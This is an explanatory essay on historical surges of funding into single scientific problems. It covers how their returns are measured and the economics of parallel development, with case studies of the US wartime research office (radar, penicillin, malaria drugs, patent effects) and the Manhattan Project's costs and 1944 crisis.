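# Historical surges of funding into a single scientific problem and their returns

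## What a funding surge is and how its returns are measured

A funding surge is a rise in spending on one scientific problem to several times its former level within a few years. Governments have paid for most of the large ones, usually during a war, an epidemic or a contest with a rival power. American examples include the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for about $37 billion in 2023 prices, the Apollo program, which put people on the Moon for about $177 billion, and Operation Warp Speed, the COVID-19 vaccine program of 2020, which cost about $21 billion. *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, by D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, gives these figures and discusses which other problems deserve the same treatment. Deciding that requires knowing what the money achieved, which is harder to establish than what it cost.

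### Three things people call the return

The return is sometimes measured as acceleration, or how much earlier a result arrived because of the surge. Operation Warp Speed got vaccines through clinical trials in ten months, while a new vaccine usually takes about ten years. Measuring the acceleration would require knowing how long these vaccines would have taken in a pandemic with ordinary funding. Nobody observed that, and the ten-year figure can't replace it because it comes from vaccines developed in ordinary conditions.

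"Return" can also mean the value of reaching the goal compared with the cost. D'Souza and colleagues cite a forecast that the pandemic would cost the United States about $26 billion a day. At that rate, ending the pandemic's harm one day sooner would have more than covered Operation Warp Speed's official budget of $18 billion.

That comparison puts a price on time, and the economist Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, gives the general form. A finished project opens a stream of benefits that runs for years, and a delay costs whatever would have flowed in the meantime. The sponsor should pick the finishing date T that makes the following as large as possible:

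∫ from T to H of v(t) · e^(−rt) dt − C(T)

Here v(t) is the rate at which benefits flow at time t, r is the discount rate (how fast a dollar loses value as one waits for it), H is the last date the sponsor cares about, and C(T) is the cost of finishing by T, which rises as T moves earlier. At the best date, finishing a month sooner would add as much cost as a month of benefits is worth. A sponsor facing a war or a pandemic should therefore accept waste that would be foolish if the solution could wait.

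Finally, "return" can mean wider economic effects, including spillovers, which are benefits that fall outside the problem or organization the research was for. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, trace one such effect to American military research in World War II, finding that by 1970 the places and technologies with the most wartime money were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than those with none.

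The word "return" is also often used for a much weaker kind of figure. According to Fierce Biotech's *Despite delays, NIH grants generated a 250% return on $36.6B investment*, each dollar of grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, generated $2.57 in 2025. The number comes from the advocacy group United for Medical Research, whose report *NIH's Role in Sustaining the U.S. Economy* (2026) describes money from jobs and purchases cycling through local businesses. Almost any spending produces a number like that, and it doesn't measure whether any disease is closer to a cure.

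### Average and marginal returns

The average return of a program is its total benefit divided by its total cost. The marginal return is the extra benefit from the last dollar spent. Anyone deciding whether to add money needs the marginal return, because a program can have a high average return even if its last billion dollars achieved nothing. The marginal return is usually lower than the average because funders with any ability to tell good projects from poor ones fund the good ones first. Each further dollar then achieves less than the one before, a pattern called diminishing returns.

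For research and development (R&D) as a whole, Clancy, in *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D*, puts rough numbers on both. The average comes from a formula by the economists Jones and Summers:

benefits ÷ costs = g / (s × r)

Income per head in the United States has grown by about g = 1.8 percent a year since the 1950s. The country has spent about s = 6.5 percent of its output on research and on the investment that puts new ideas to use. With a discount rate of r = 5 percent, each dollar spent returns about g/(rs) = $5.50. This estimate depends on the assumption that the spending caused all of the growth. It also leaves out health gains that don't show up in income, and Clancy would roughly double the figure to include them.

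Clancy guesses that the marginal dollar of government research returns $2 to $5, before any such doubling. Part of the evidence comes from the 2008 financial crisis, when the NIH received unexpected stimulus money. Park, Lee and Kim compared publications from the extra research with those from the normal budget and found that the extra research did 7 to 43 percent worse, depending on the measure. Reducing $5.50 by that much gives $3.14 to $5.12. However, two studies of federal research over about seventy years found effects of budget changes as large as the average would imply.

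Neither set of studies covers funding increases as large as a surge. Clancy knows of no good evidence on how returns change over very large swings in spending, and doubts that a tenfold increase would still bring good returns. Gross and Sampat likewise note that most existing evidence comes from marginal changes in funding. An estimate from a 10 percent budget increase is a poor guide to the returns on a 500 percent increase, so much of the evidence on surges has to come from historical cases.

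### The counterfactual, time lags and research prices

The counterfactual is what would have happened, and when, without the surge. Every claim that a surge sped up progress relies on a guess about this. The guess has to include what the scientists would otherwise have worked on, as well as how the problem would have progressed, because scientists who join a crash program leave other work undone.

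Comparing years of high and low spending is not enough to show what the spending achieved, because something else may have affected both the spending and the result. If a government raises research budgets in recessions, for example, the comparison can make research look like the cause of the slump. In *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, Clancy describes how the economists Fieldhouse and Mertens avoid this problem by focusing on budget changes with causes unrelated to the state of the economy, such as the rivalry with the Soviet Union that drove up spending on space. Wars and epidemics are useful in the same way because they determine when a surge happens for reasons that have little to do with the science, although officials still choose which problems get the money.

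Time lags make attribution harder. Clancy treats about 20 years as a reasonable estimate of the delay between basic science and the technology that draws on it. Five years after a surge in basic research, an evaluator will find very little. After twenty, the resulting technology will draw on so much other work that no single program can be credited with it. The patent effects that Gross and Sampat measured were still growing 25 years after the war. Surges aimed at a finished product are much easier to judge, which is one reason they dominate discussions of the subject.

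Spending figures also need correcting for inflation, and using general consumer prices corrects too little if the price of research rises faster. The US government keeps a separate index for medical research, covering staff, supplies and equipment, which has historically risen faster than the general price index for the economy. NIH funding rose about 75 percent, from $27.2 billion in the 2003 fiscal year to $47.5 billion in 2026. Yet its purchasing power fell by an estimated 10.3 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026).

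### More research or dearer research

A surge can push up the price of research. If money for a field suddenly doubles while the number of people able to do the work stays the same, employers bid against each other and salaries rise. How much they rise depends on the supply elasticity of researchers, written e, which is the percentage increase in researchers working on a problem when their pay or funding rises by one percent.

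A simple model shows how the money splits. Suppose that all spending S goes on pay, so that S equals the wage w times the number of researchers L. By the definition of elasticity, L grows in proportion to w^e. Spending then grows as w^(1+e), and turning that around gives:

- the wage grows as S^(1/(1+e))
- the number of researchers grows as S^(e/(1+e))

With e = 1, doubling the money gets the field about 41 percent more researchers (a factor of the square root of two), each of whom costs about 41 percent more. Ten times the money gets only 3.2 times as many researchers. If e is lower, more of the money goes to higher costs per researcher and less to additional researchers. The paper *Defensive Hiring* gives a very low estimate, finding that a 1 percent higher payoff draws about 0.14 percent more inventors into a field. At that value, doubling the money would add only 9 percent more people.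 But the payoff in that study is the market value of patents, so the estimate is only a rough proxy for the response to grants or salaries.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found in American wage data that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, most of all in fields close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that conventional estimates of the effects of research policy may be 30 to 50 percent too high. Private firms also have to pay the higher wages, so some of the new public research displaces theirs.

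The model leaves out equipment and training time. Leaving out equipment probably makes it underestimate how much research a surge buys. Makers of laboratory machines can often expand faster than universities can produce physicists, so a surge spent mostly on hardware should lose less to rising prices. Because training takes time, e is small in the first year or two, when the only recruits are people who already have the skills, and larger once students have had time to respond. The same total should therefore buy more research over ten years than over three. The model also treats every recruit as equally able, so it overestimates the returns if the best people were already in the field.

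### Parallel and sequential development

A sponsor can speed up research by putting more people on one approach or by funding several approaches at once. In parallel development, the sponsor pursues several approaches together so that one succeeds sooner, but also pays for those that fail. In sequential development, the sponsor tries them one after another, which costs less and allows learning along the way but takes longer.

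*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) is the classic analysis, written by Richard Nelson, an economist at RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force. Nelson argued that the cheapest way to develop something may be to run rival projects through the early, inexpensive stages and then choose between them. The case for this is clearest when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system.

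Scherer retells Nelson's example of a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4 it is a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it is a poor design, which needs $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force completes a poor design only if it has no good one. The table gives the expected results, and its last column adds Nelson's assumed cost of delay, $1 million per month.

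| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three in turn | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Two prototypes beat one on both cost and time. The second costs $10 million but saves more than that by making an expensive poor design less likely. A third is worth building only because the time it saves is worth money, and a fourth is not worth building. Scherer added the bottom row, in which a developer builds one prototype, tests it, and starts another only if the first is poor. Nelson had compared only different numbers of simultaneous prototypes. Scherer's plan is the cheapest in the table and also the slowest. It beats the parallel plans if a month of delay costs less than about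 half a million dollars.

Behind the table is a general formula. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.4, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 40 percent with one attempt, 64 percent with two, 78 percent with three and 87 percent with four. Each attempt costs the same, but the gain shrinks from 40 percentage points to 24, then 14, then 9, so returns diminish. These figures assume that attempts fail independently, and shared causes of failure can lower them considerably. For four leading COVID-19 vaccine candidates, D'Souza and colleagues estimate a 74 percent chance of at least one success if failures are independent, but 63 percent when their model includes shared causes of failure.

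Real programs can run some projects in parallel and others in sequence. In one of Scherer's calculations, each project has a 5 percent chance of success and the sponsor wants a 95 percent chance overall. The cheapest schedule over six periods allows for 60 projects but starts only 6 in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, stopping as soon as one succeeds. The case for running projects in sequence is stronger if teams can learn from earlier failures, and weaker if teams working in parallel learn from each other.

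Sponsors can also save time by overlapping steps that would normally follow one another. The most expensive way to do this is at-risk investment, which means building production capacity before anyone knows whether the product works. In both the fighter example and Scherer's later models, shortening a program past some point raises its cost. Scherer recalls General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile program, insisting that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. That can be true of very slow programs, which go on paying their overheads year after year, and Nelson's second prototype is another case where speed did not cost extra.

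### How ready the science is

All of this assumes that there are approaches to try. Engineers use technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 to 9, to describe how close a technology is to use. In NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, level 1 means that the basic principles have been observed and reported. At level 4 a component works in the laboratory, at level 6 a prototype works under operational conditions, and at level 9 the system has worked on real missions. The US Government Accountability Office's guide *Technology Readiness Levels* explains that other agencies have adapted the definitions to their own products.

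D'Souza and colleagues argue that surges suit problems in the middle of the readiness scale. Near the top there is little left to invent. Near the bottom, they write, crash programs "can consolidate and apply new science, but they rarely generate it". They cite an American commission that produced a licensed flu vaccine in under two years during World War II, drawing on research under way since the 1930s. By contrast, they note, crash programs for anthrax and other poorly understood pathogens failed in the 1940s. Two examples cannot establish a rule, but the reasoning is plausible. At a low readiness level, a sponsor often cannot specify the product and so lacks a success metric, an agreed measurement that shows quickly whether an attempt has brought the goal nearer. Without one, it is hard to know which projects to drop.

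### Two traps in learning from history

Lists of past surges tend to favor famous successes, because programs that spent heavily and faded away are written about less. D'Souza and colleagues drew up their list of past American missions by asking an AI chatbot for important government projects with a tangible goal and a deadline, then keeping those that cost more than $1 billion. They admit that the choice is subjective. The list omits the War on Cancer, and of the seven research programs it includes, only the Strategic Defense Initiative, the space-based missile shield of the 1980s, plainly failed to deliver the intended system. A reader who took the list as a fair sample would conclude that surges nearly always work.

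The other trap is that surges tend to come when a problem already looks solvable. Officials prefer to put billions into something experts believe can work, and experts believe it because earlier, cheaper research has gone well. This was true of the wartime flu vaccine and of the COVID-19 vaccines based on messenger RNA, a technology already at about level 6 or 7 when the pandemic began. A quick result after the money arrives may therefore owe more to the state of the science than to the money. Both traps make surges look better than they are, so the ten cases that follow deliberately include programs that disappointed as well as those that reached their goal, and they come from wars, epidemics, an energy crisis, a space race and peacetime science.

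## The US wartime research office, 1940–1945, and its effects after the war

In June 1940, as France fell to Germany, a group of American science administrators asked President Roosevelt to put civilian scientists to work on weapons. Their leader was Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research organization. Roosevelt approved Bush's one-page proposal on June 12, and by the end of the month Bush was chairing a new National Defense Research Committee. A year later Roosevelt put the committee inside a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), with Bush as director. OSRD could pay for engineering as well as research and had a medical branch, the Committee on Medical Research.

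Before the war the federal government paid for very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. The budget of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) was $6.2 million in 1940–41, $39.6 million the next year and $142.5 million in 1942–43, a 23-fold rise in two years. By mid-1946 it had spent about $536 million (over $9 billion in 2022 prices) on more than 2,500 contracts. These totals come from *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022).

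### How the office chose and paid for research

OSRD bought research from universities and firms instead of doing it in its own laboratories. Ideas for weapons projects could come from OSRD's scientists, the Army or Navy, or an ally. One of the office's sections then drafted a plan specifying a likely contractor, a cost and a duration. A committee voted on the plans every week, and Bush made the final decision. In medicine, laboratories submitted their own proposals, and panels of outside researchers gave each one a letter grade, in an early use of peer review.

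The contracts stated a goal in general terms and left the method to the researcher. They ran for short periods, such as six months, with an informal understanding that good progress would bring an extension. Contractors usually started work weeks or months before anyone signed. Patents caused more trouble, because the first contracts let the government decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign. Bush's committee then offered firms the first right to patent, while the government got a free license for military use. The committee kept the original terms where the government had paid to build the laboratory, as it had for radar.

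Army and Navy officers helped set priorities and followed projects through to production. Bush's first condition for any project was that it help win the current war, so he ranked the atomic bomb above advanced rockets. The office therefore had something close to a success metric, since a device had to work in the field soon. But military testers sometimes misused a device or drew the wrong conclusion from a trial, so OSRD eventually sent scientists along with the equipment.

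The supply of scientists limited the office more than money did. By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, OSRD projects had already involved 78 percent of the country's leading physicists and 52 percent of its leading chemists, and no budget could have produced many more in time. The office got its researchers by moving them off other work, and patriotism greatly reduced the need to attract them with higher pay. The $536 million doesn't account for the research they left undone.

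### Radar

Radar detects aircraft and ships by sending out radio waves and picking up the echoes. The basic science was well known by 1940, but equipment for the very high frequencies that the military wanted was still too primitive to use. That autumn a British mission brought over the cavity magnetron, a tube that generates powerful microwaves. Bush's committee set up the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to exploit the device, choosing the name to disguise the laboratory's purpose.

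The laboratory opened in November 1940 with about 20 scientists, and its staff eventually grew to nearly 4,000. By January 1941, the scientists were testing radar sets on the roofs of MIT buildings. The committee rejected a proposal to divide the work among several universities, because the parts of a radar system have to work together and separating their designers would have made that harder. It did assign the jamming of enemy radar to a separate laboratory at Harvard.

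Gross and Sampat describe this as a mostly sequential program, in which each set improved on the last. The magnetron had settled the biggest technical question, so there was less reason to pay for rival approaches. Production was harder than expected. The scientists had planned to give manufacturers a rough working model, but few companies had the experience to build from one. Instead, firms sent engineers to the laboratory to learn about each device, and the laboratory's scientists then went with it to the factory.

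By 1945 the military had bought more than $3 billion of radar, over five times what OSRD spent on all research. The surge in research more plausibly saved a few years than the 20 implied by MIT's 1946 account, but a few years determined whether the equipment was used before the war ended. The account, which Gross and Sampat quote in their study of wartime patents, credited MIT's radar laboratory with advancing its field by 25 years in five. MIT had run the laboratory and was not a neutral judge. American military laboratories had also been experimenting with radar before 1940, and Britain had already developed the most important component.

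### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming reported in 1929 that a mold produced something that stopped bacteria from growing. Ten years later an Oxford laboratory under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain purified the substance, penicillin, but wartime Britain couldn't make enough of it for human tests. Florey took the problem to the United States in 1941. The Committee on Medical Research backed efforts both to grow the mold on a much larger scale and to work out the molecule's structure so that it could be made chemically. The committee at first thought chemical synthesis was the more likely route to mass production.

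Growing the mold was a production problem, and the committee put little research money into it. It persuaded reluctant drug companies to take part and put them in touch with a government laboratory that knew how to get high yields from mold. It also arranged antitrust waivers so that the firms could cooperate. The firms paid for their own development work. The committee then organized clinical trials, which collected reports on more than 10,000 patients. Once the results looked good, the War Production Board, the agency that controlled scarce materials, recruited 20 firms for large-scale production, and another government body helped pay for factories.

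Treating one patient took about a million units of penicillin, so the monthly output converts easily into patients.

| Date | Units produced per month | Patients that could be treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 10 million | 10 |
| 1942 | 40 million | 40 |
| December 1943 | 425 million | 425 |
| June 1944 | 117.5 billion | 117,500 |
| June 1945 | nearly 650 billion | nearly 650,000 |

The cost of a million units of penicillin fell from $200 to less than $10. The drug's medical promise had been known for years, but no American firm was making it when the war began, so mass production would almost certainly have come later without the government's effort. The acceleration came mostly from coordination, clinical testing and building factories, with very little from research grants.

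The chemical route failed. Scientists had promised results within months, but the chemistry was harder than they had thought. British and American teams shared too little information and had too little penicillin to experiment on. The committee closed the program once the mold-grown drug had succeeded. While the program ran, a company deciding whether to build a fermentation plant had to consider that a synthetic drug might soon make the plant worthless. The historian Neushul, whom Gross and Sampat cite, reports that this fear allegedly slowed investment. This problem does not arise in Nelson's fighter example, because the Air Force pays for every prototype. Where private firms pay for the factories, a sponsor who backs two routes may have to protect the investors in each against the success of the other.

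The chemical work had some value later. It helped chemists to develop the partly synthetic penicillins that came into use in the 1950s.

### The search for malaria drugs

American troops in the Pacific depended on quinine, a malaria drug made from tree bark. When Japan seized Java in 1942, the United States lost nearly all its supply. The Committee on Medical Research responded with a wide search for substitutes. Companies and universities contributed compounds, and a central office catalogued them, keeping some details confidential to protect the firms. Researchers tested over 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. Across the committee's research, human subjects sometimes included prisoners and people living in institutions, which would not be allowed today.

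The troops used atabrine, which a German company had developed before the war and American firms were already making. Soldiers disliked it because it discolored their skin and upset their stomachs, and nobody knew whether the drug or the American manufacturing process caused these effects. In 1943 the committee's researchers established that it was safe and effective. General Douglas MacArthur in effect ordered his troops to take it, and malaria cases had fallen sharply by 1944.

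Most of the benefit during the war came from a small part of the malaria program, the testing of an existing drug. The search for new compounds produced chloroquine, which arrived too late for the war but became one of the main treatments for malaria afterward. An evaluator would have counted the search as a failure in 1945 but a success in 1955.

### What the patents show

Three programs can't show what the office achieved overall, and they are among its best-known ones. Gross and Sampat looked for effects across the whole portfolio in the patent study, which appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2023. They divided American invention into clusters, each consisting of one technology area in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT is. For each cluster they calculated the OSRD rate, the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from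 OSRD-funded work. They then estimated this equation for the clusters with at least one such patent:

ln(patents in cluster c in year t) = β(t) × ln(OSRD rate of c) + α(c) + δ(t) + error

The term α(c) removes permanent differences between clusters, and δ(t) removes changes that affected all of them in a given year. β(t) then measures how much more patenting had grown by year t in the more heavily funded clusters than in the less heavily funded ones.

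Before 1940 there was no significant gap in growth, so OSRD had not simply picked clusters that were already growing faster. The gap widened during the war, narrowed briefly when the contracts ended, and then grew for 25 years. Doubling a cluster's OSRD rate was associated with 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. The most heavily funded clusters had the lead of 40 to 50 percent. In Middlesex County, communications patents rose nearly 30-fold during the war, then fell almost to their prewar level. By 1965 they were more than ten times the prewar level.

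The whole effect came from the 5 percent of counties that had patented the most in the 1930s, and it was strongest in electronics. The money seems to have strengthened existing research centers, but it did not create new ones.

The effects of this five-year burst of spending kept growing after the war, possibly because the government kept paying for research in the same places during the Cold War. Another possible explanation is agglomeration, the tendency of firms and inventors to gather where they can share skilled workers, suppliers and ideas. Gross and Sampat found that the effect of the wartime money did not change when they adjusted for the share of each cluster's postwar patents that had government funding. It was also similar in clusters with a lot of postwar government research and in those with little. The growth came mainly from firms that had not produced OSRD patents, including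 new firms and firms from elsewhere, which is consistent with agglomeration.

These tests don't entirely rule out the influence of the Cold War. They measure patents from government-funded research, but the military also bought electronics in large quantities. A company with a big order could afford its own research and patent the results, and in this data those patents would look like an effect of agglomeration.

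It's also unclear how much of the gain was new invention and how much was invention that moved from elsewhere. Clusters with little OSRD money lost ground after the war, possibly because research relocated to the favored ones. Gross and Sampat therefore compared the United States with Britain and France. In the technologies with the most OSRD funding, American patenting after the war was over 40 percent higher relative to those countries, after allowing for general differences between countries and technologies. This is good evidence that American invention shifted toward electronics and communications, but weaker evidence that OSRD's contracts caused all of the shift, because the war also trained large numbers of people to operate and repair radar, created a military market for the equipment, and damaged European competitors.

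Patents also don't measure much of what the office was meant to achieve. They don't reflect the military value of radar, and they are a particularly poor measure of medical progress because medical researchers in the 1940s generally thought it wrong to patent publicly funded work.

### Wartime medicine

In *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, Gross and Sampat (2025) measured the effects of the medical program using scientific papers and new drugs. The program was small, with 590 contracts costing about $21 million, or $400 million in 2024 prices. Gross and Sampat sorted 5.5 million papers from 1930 to 1970 by subject and compared subjects that had at least one wartime contract with those that had none.

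Among subjects that scientists had barely studied before the war, the funded ones grew quickly during it and stayed ahead of the unfunded ones. As late as 1970, the number of papers published on them each year was still 50 to 100 percent higher than before the war, relative to unfunded subjects. Among well-established subjects, the funded ones had lost their lead by 1970. They had also been growing faster than the unfunded ones before the war, so the comparison is weaker evidence of the funding's effect. For the neglected subjects, Gross and Sampat found a larger increase in basic research (40 to 50 percent) than in clinical research (25 to 30 percent), although the contracts had been for practical problems. Penicillin, for example, gave doctors a new treatment and biologists a new substance to explain.

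The war itself might have drawn scientists to these subjects, even without contracts. To check, Gross and Sampat ran the same analysis on the medical problems of World War I, when there was no comparable program, and found little lasting effect. This supports their case, although medical science in 1918 may have had fewer opportunities for progress. Adjusting for later NIH grants did not change their results.

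The findings on drugs are less secure. In the 1950s, drug categories that the program had supported produced one or two more new drugs a year than other categories. But the list of new drugs begins in 1940, so nobody can check whether those categories were already ahead. The committee had also chosen capable firms, which may explain some of the difference. Pfizer's history is some evidence that the war changed what firms could do. In the 1930s the company's main product was citric acid, which it made by fermentation. Its skill in fermentation brought it into the penicillin program, and after the war it used that experience to become a major drug developer.

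In World War I, disease killed slightly more American servicemen than injuries did. In World War II, it killed only about 7 for every 100 who died of injuries. Wartime medicine deserves some of the credit, but the drop overstates the program's return. The influenza pandemic of 1918 had greatly inflated the earlier figure, and some of the improvement came from treatments that predated the program, such as the sulfa drugs.

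### Why Bush warned against copying the wartime model

In November 1944 Roosevelt asked Bush what peacetime science could learn from OSRD, in a letter that Bush had helped to draft. *Science The Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945), the reply, called for the government to fund basic research in universities and to let scientists choose their own subjects. Bush also warned that "we must proceed with caution in carrying over the methods which work in wartime," such as OSRD's, because the conditions of peace were so different.

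One reason was that wartime research had relied on earlier discoveries, and an agency that worked this way permanently would run short of discoveries to apply. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Bush's senior colleagues, said that the time for basic research is before a crisis. The three programs fit this view. Radar used known physics and a British tube, penicillin came from Fleming and Oxford, and the malaria drug used in the war was German. Where the necessary chemistry was missing, as with synthetic penicillin, researchers did not work it out in time, despite the money and urgency.

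Bush also thought that the wartime style of funding was wrong for basic research. Such research, he wrote, "ceases to be basic if immediate results are expected on short-term support." A six-month contract is much better suited to developing a radar component than to studying an open question in biology. Bush wanted stable funding and an end to the wartime restrictions on research.

His warning also had a political purpose. Bush was a conservative who disliked government direction of science, and he was arguing against Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia. Kilgore wanted public research to serve social needs and wanted the money spread more widely among regions and institutions. The patent study supports Kilgore's fear that concentrated funding would lead to lasting concentration of research. It also supports Bush's belief that federal research money pays off, although most of that money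 went to applied work. The medical study suggests that applied work can stimulate basic science, while Bush had put much more emphasis on how basic science leads to applications.

Congress argued for five years over the single research agency that both men wanted. Meanwhile, the NIH, the new Atomic Energy Commission and the military took over OSRD's remaining contracts. The National Science Foundation, created in 1950, began as a minor funder. The NIH kept the wartime system of peer review and paid universities' overhead costs as OSRD had, but it left the choice of problems mainly to the scientists who applied for grants.

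## The Manhattan Project

People who call for a return to wartime methods usually mean the Manhattan Project rather than OSRD, where the work on the atomic bomb began. Wellerstein (2013) notes in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* that they have asked for new Manhattan Projects on cancer, solar power and even nutritional supplements. The original was a gamble because its leaders spent most of the money on factories, which they ordered before they knew which production methods would work.

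### From a laboratory finding to a construction program

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium atoms split into two roughly equal pieces when struck by neutrons. Physicists named the process fission and soon saw that each split might trigger others in a chain reaction, releasing huge amounts of energy. In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with help from the physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Roosevelt to warn that such a reaction might make a bomb possible. He believed that the German government was supporting the research. Roosevelt set up a committee to study uranium that October (Gosling, 2010, *The Manhattan Project*).

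For the next two years the government spent little. The scientists running Bush's research committee disagreed about whether fission had any military use. They consulted a panel of physicists who were not closely involved, which recommended a much stronger effort but expected useful results to take years. Even after a threefold increase, the program cost only a few hundred thousand dollars, according to Gross and Sampat.

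British calculations changed the Americans' minds. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, concluded that a bomb would need much less uranium than people had thought, and that the United States or Germany could build one. Their estimate was too optimistic, and German scientists had made a more accurate one, according to Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project*. A British emissary won over Bush and several leading physicists in the summer of 1941, and in October Roosevelt told Bush to go ahead.

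By May 1942 OSRD was funding five ways to make material for a bomb. Three separated uranium-235, the rare form that a bomb needs, from the common form of uranium. The other two used different kinds of reactor to turn uranium into plutonium, which scientists had first isolated the year before. An early history quoted by Gross and Sampat describes the methods as "five horses running neck and neck." James Conant, Bush's deputy, warned that unforeseen delays might put the slowest method six months or a year behind the fastest. He wrote that anyone who dropped some of the methods at that point might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously."

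The scientists in charge therefore proposed pilot plants for all five methods before they had proved any of them. On June 17 the committees urged Roosevelt to start building full-scale plants for the more promising processes at once, according to Time's *Atomic Age Manhattan District*. By November the leaders had decided not to wait for pilot-plant results (Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*).

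In October, General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who had taken charge that autumn, asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate the amount of material needed for each bomb. He hoped for an estimate within 25 or 50 percent, but they said they were within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer preparing for somewhere between ten and a thousand guests, but he continued planning the plants.

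On December 2, 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction. The principle was sound, but the experimental reactor would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb. By the spring of 1943 OSRD had given up on one uranium method, the centrifuge, and it soon gave up on one of the two reactor types. On May 1 it handed the remaining research to the Army. The project tested its first bomb in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. American aircraft dropped one bomb on Hiroshima on August 6 and another on Nagasaki on August 9, killing many tens of thousands of people, most of them civilians.

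### Where the money went

The project cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945 and about $2.2 billion by the end of 1946, just before a civilian agency took over. D'Souza and colleagues' figure of $37 billion in 2023 prices is one reasonable conversion. Wellerstein gives a range of $30 billion to $50 billion in today's money, depending on the method. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the spending to the end of 1945.

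| Site or purpose | Cost ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium plants) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium plants) | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy-water plants (a backup for the reactors) | 27 | 1% |

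Los Alamos dominates most accounts of the project but received only 4 percent of the money. Wellerstein (2013) shows in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that 73 percent of spending across all the sites went to plant rather than operations. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb had needed scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

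OSRD's early research contracts totaled $19 million, about 1 percent of the project's cost. In 1944 the Army spent that much in a little over a week. OSRD used the money to show that a chain reaction was possible and to narrow five production methods to three. This work settled whether to build, but it left much of the science unfinished. The physicist Henry Smyth, who wrote the government's 1945 report on the project, described many items in the 1943 plutonium program as whole fields that scientists could usefully study for years. The laboratories worked on them while contractors built the plants.

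Employment rose almost as fast as spending. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives a peak of 125,310 workers in June 1944, less than two years after the Army became involved. Only a couple of thousand worked at Los Alamos. Each month, 20 percent of the builders at Hanford left, so about half a million people had worked on the project by the end of the war. The project also had priority for scarce labor and materials, which a budget alone could not have secured in wartime.

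The project kept to its schedule much better than to its budget. In December 1942 Bush and Conant expected six bombs in the first half of 1945, at a cost of $400 million. The project had three by that summer, at nearly five times the cost. When work proved harder than expected, Groves spent more instead of waiting.

Brookings divides the wartime total by the four devices built, including the test device and one that the military never used, and gets an average cost of $5 billion per bomb in 1996 prices. The marginal cost of a fifth bomb would have been far lower, because the plants already existed.

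### The crisis of 1944

By the spring of 1944 the project had spent more than $600 million and was in danger of failing to produce a bomb. The two uranium processes at Oak Ridge were behind schedule and had not reached the purity needed for a bomb. Los Alamos had put most of its effort into a design meant to work with either uranium or plutonium. Its first reactor-made plutonium arrived in April and behaved differently from the tiny samples tested earlier. By July the scientists were sure that the design would never work with plutonium. Hanford was about to produce plutonium that nobody could use, and there was almost no uranium for a uranium bomb.

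Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory within two weeks and moved most of its staff to a second design, which a small group had been developing as a backup. The uranium bomb was far enough along to release people for this work. As he closed down the failed approach, Oppenheimer told Groves that for the next month the laboratory should be able to restart it without losing more than a month.

At Oak Ridge, the managers stopped treating the uranium separation processes as competitors. Oppenheimer suggested adding thermal diffusion, which the project had rejected at the start, to do the first part of the separation and supply the other plants with its product. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build the new plant, and by the following spring the managers had decided to run all three processes in sequence. The new plant cost about $16 million, less than 1 percent of the project's total cost.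 Lenfle thinks combining the processes very probably saved the uranium bomb.

Nelson used the atomic bomb as an example in his 1959 paper on parallel development. Lenfle argues that in 1944 managers not only chose between rival approaches but also combined them, moved people between them and added one they had rejected. Combining them was possible because every uranium plant made the same product at a different level of purity. Managers could therefore compare the plants' results directly and feed one plant's output into the next, which few research problems allow.

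Spare money helped with the recovery, since Groves could order a new plant without closing an old one, but it was not enough by itself. Thermal diffusion was available only because a Navy scientist, Philip Abelson, had kept working on it outside the project. The backup bomb design had cost little to maintain, and Oppenheimer and Groves had kept it because they did not trust the leading design even when it looked safe. A sponsor who had backed only the leading uranium process and the leading bomb design would probably have had no bomb by August 1945, though this cannot be tested.

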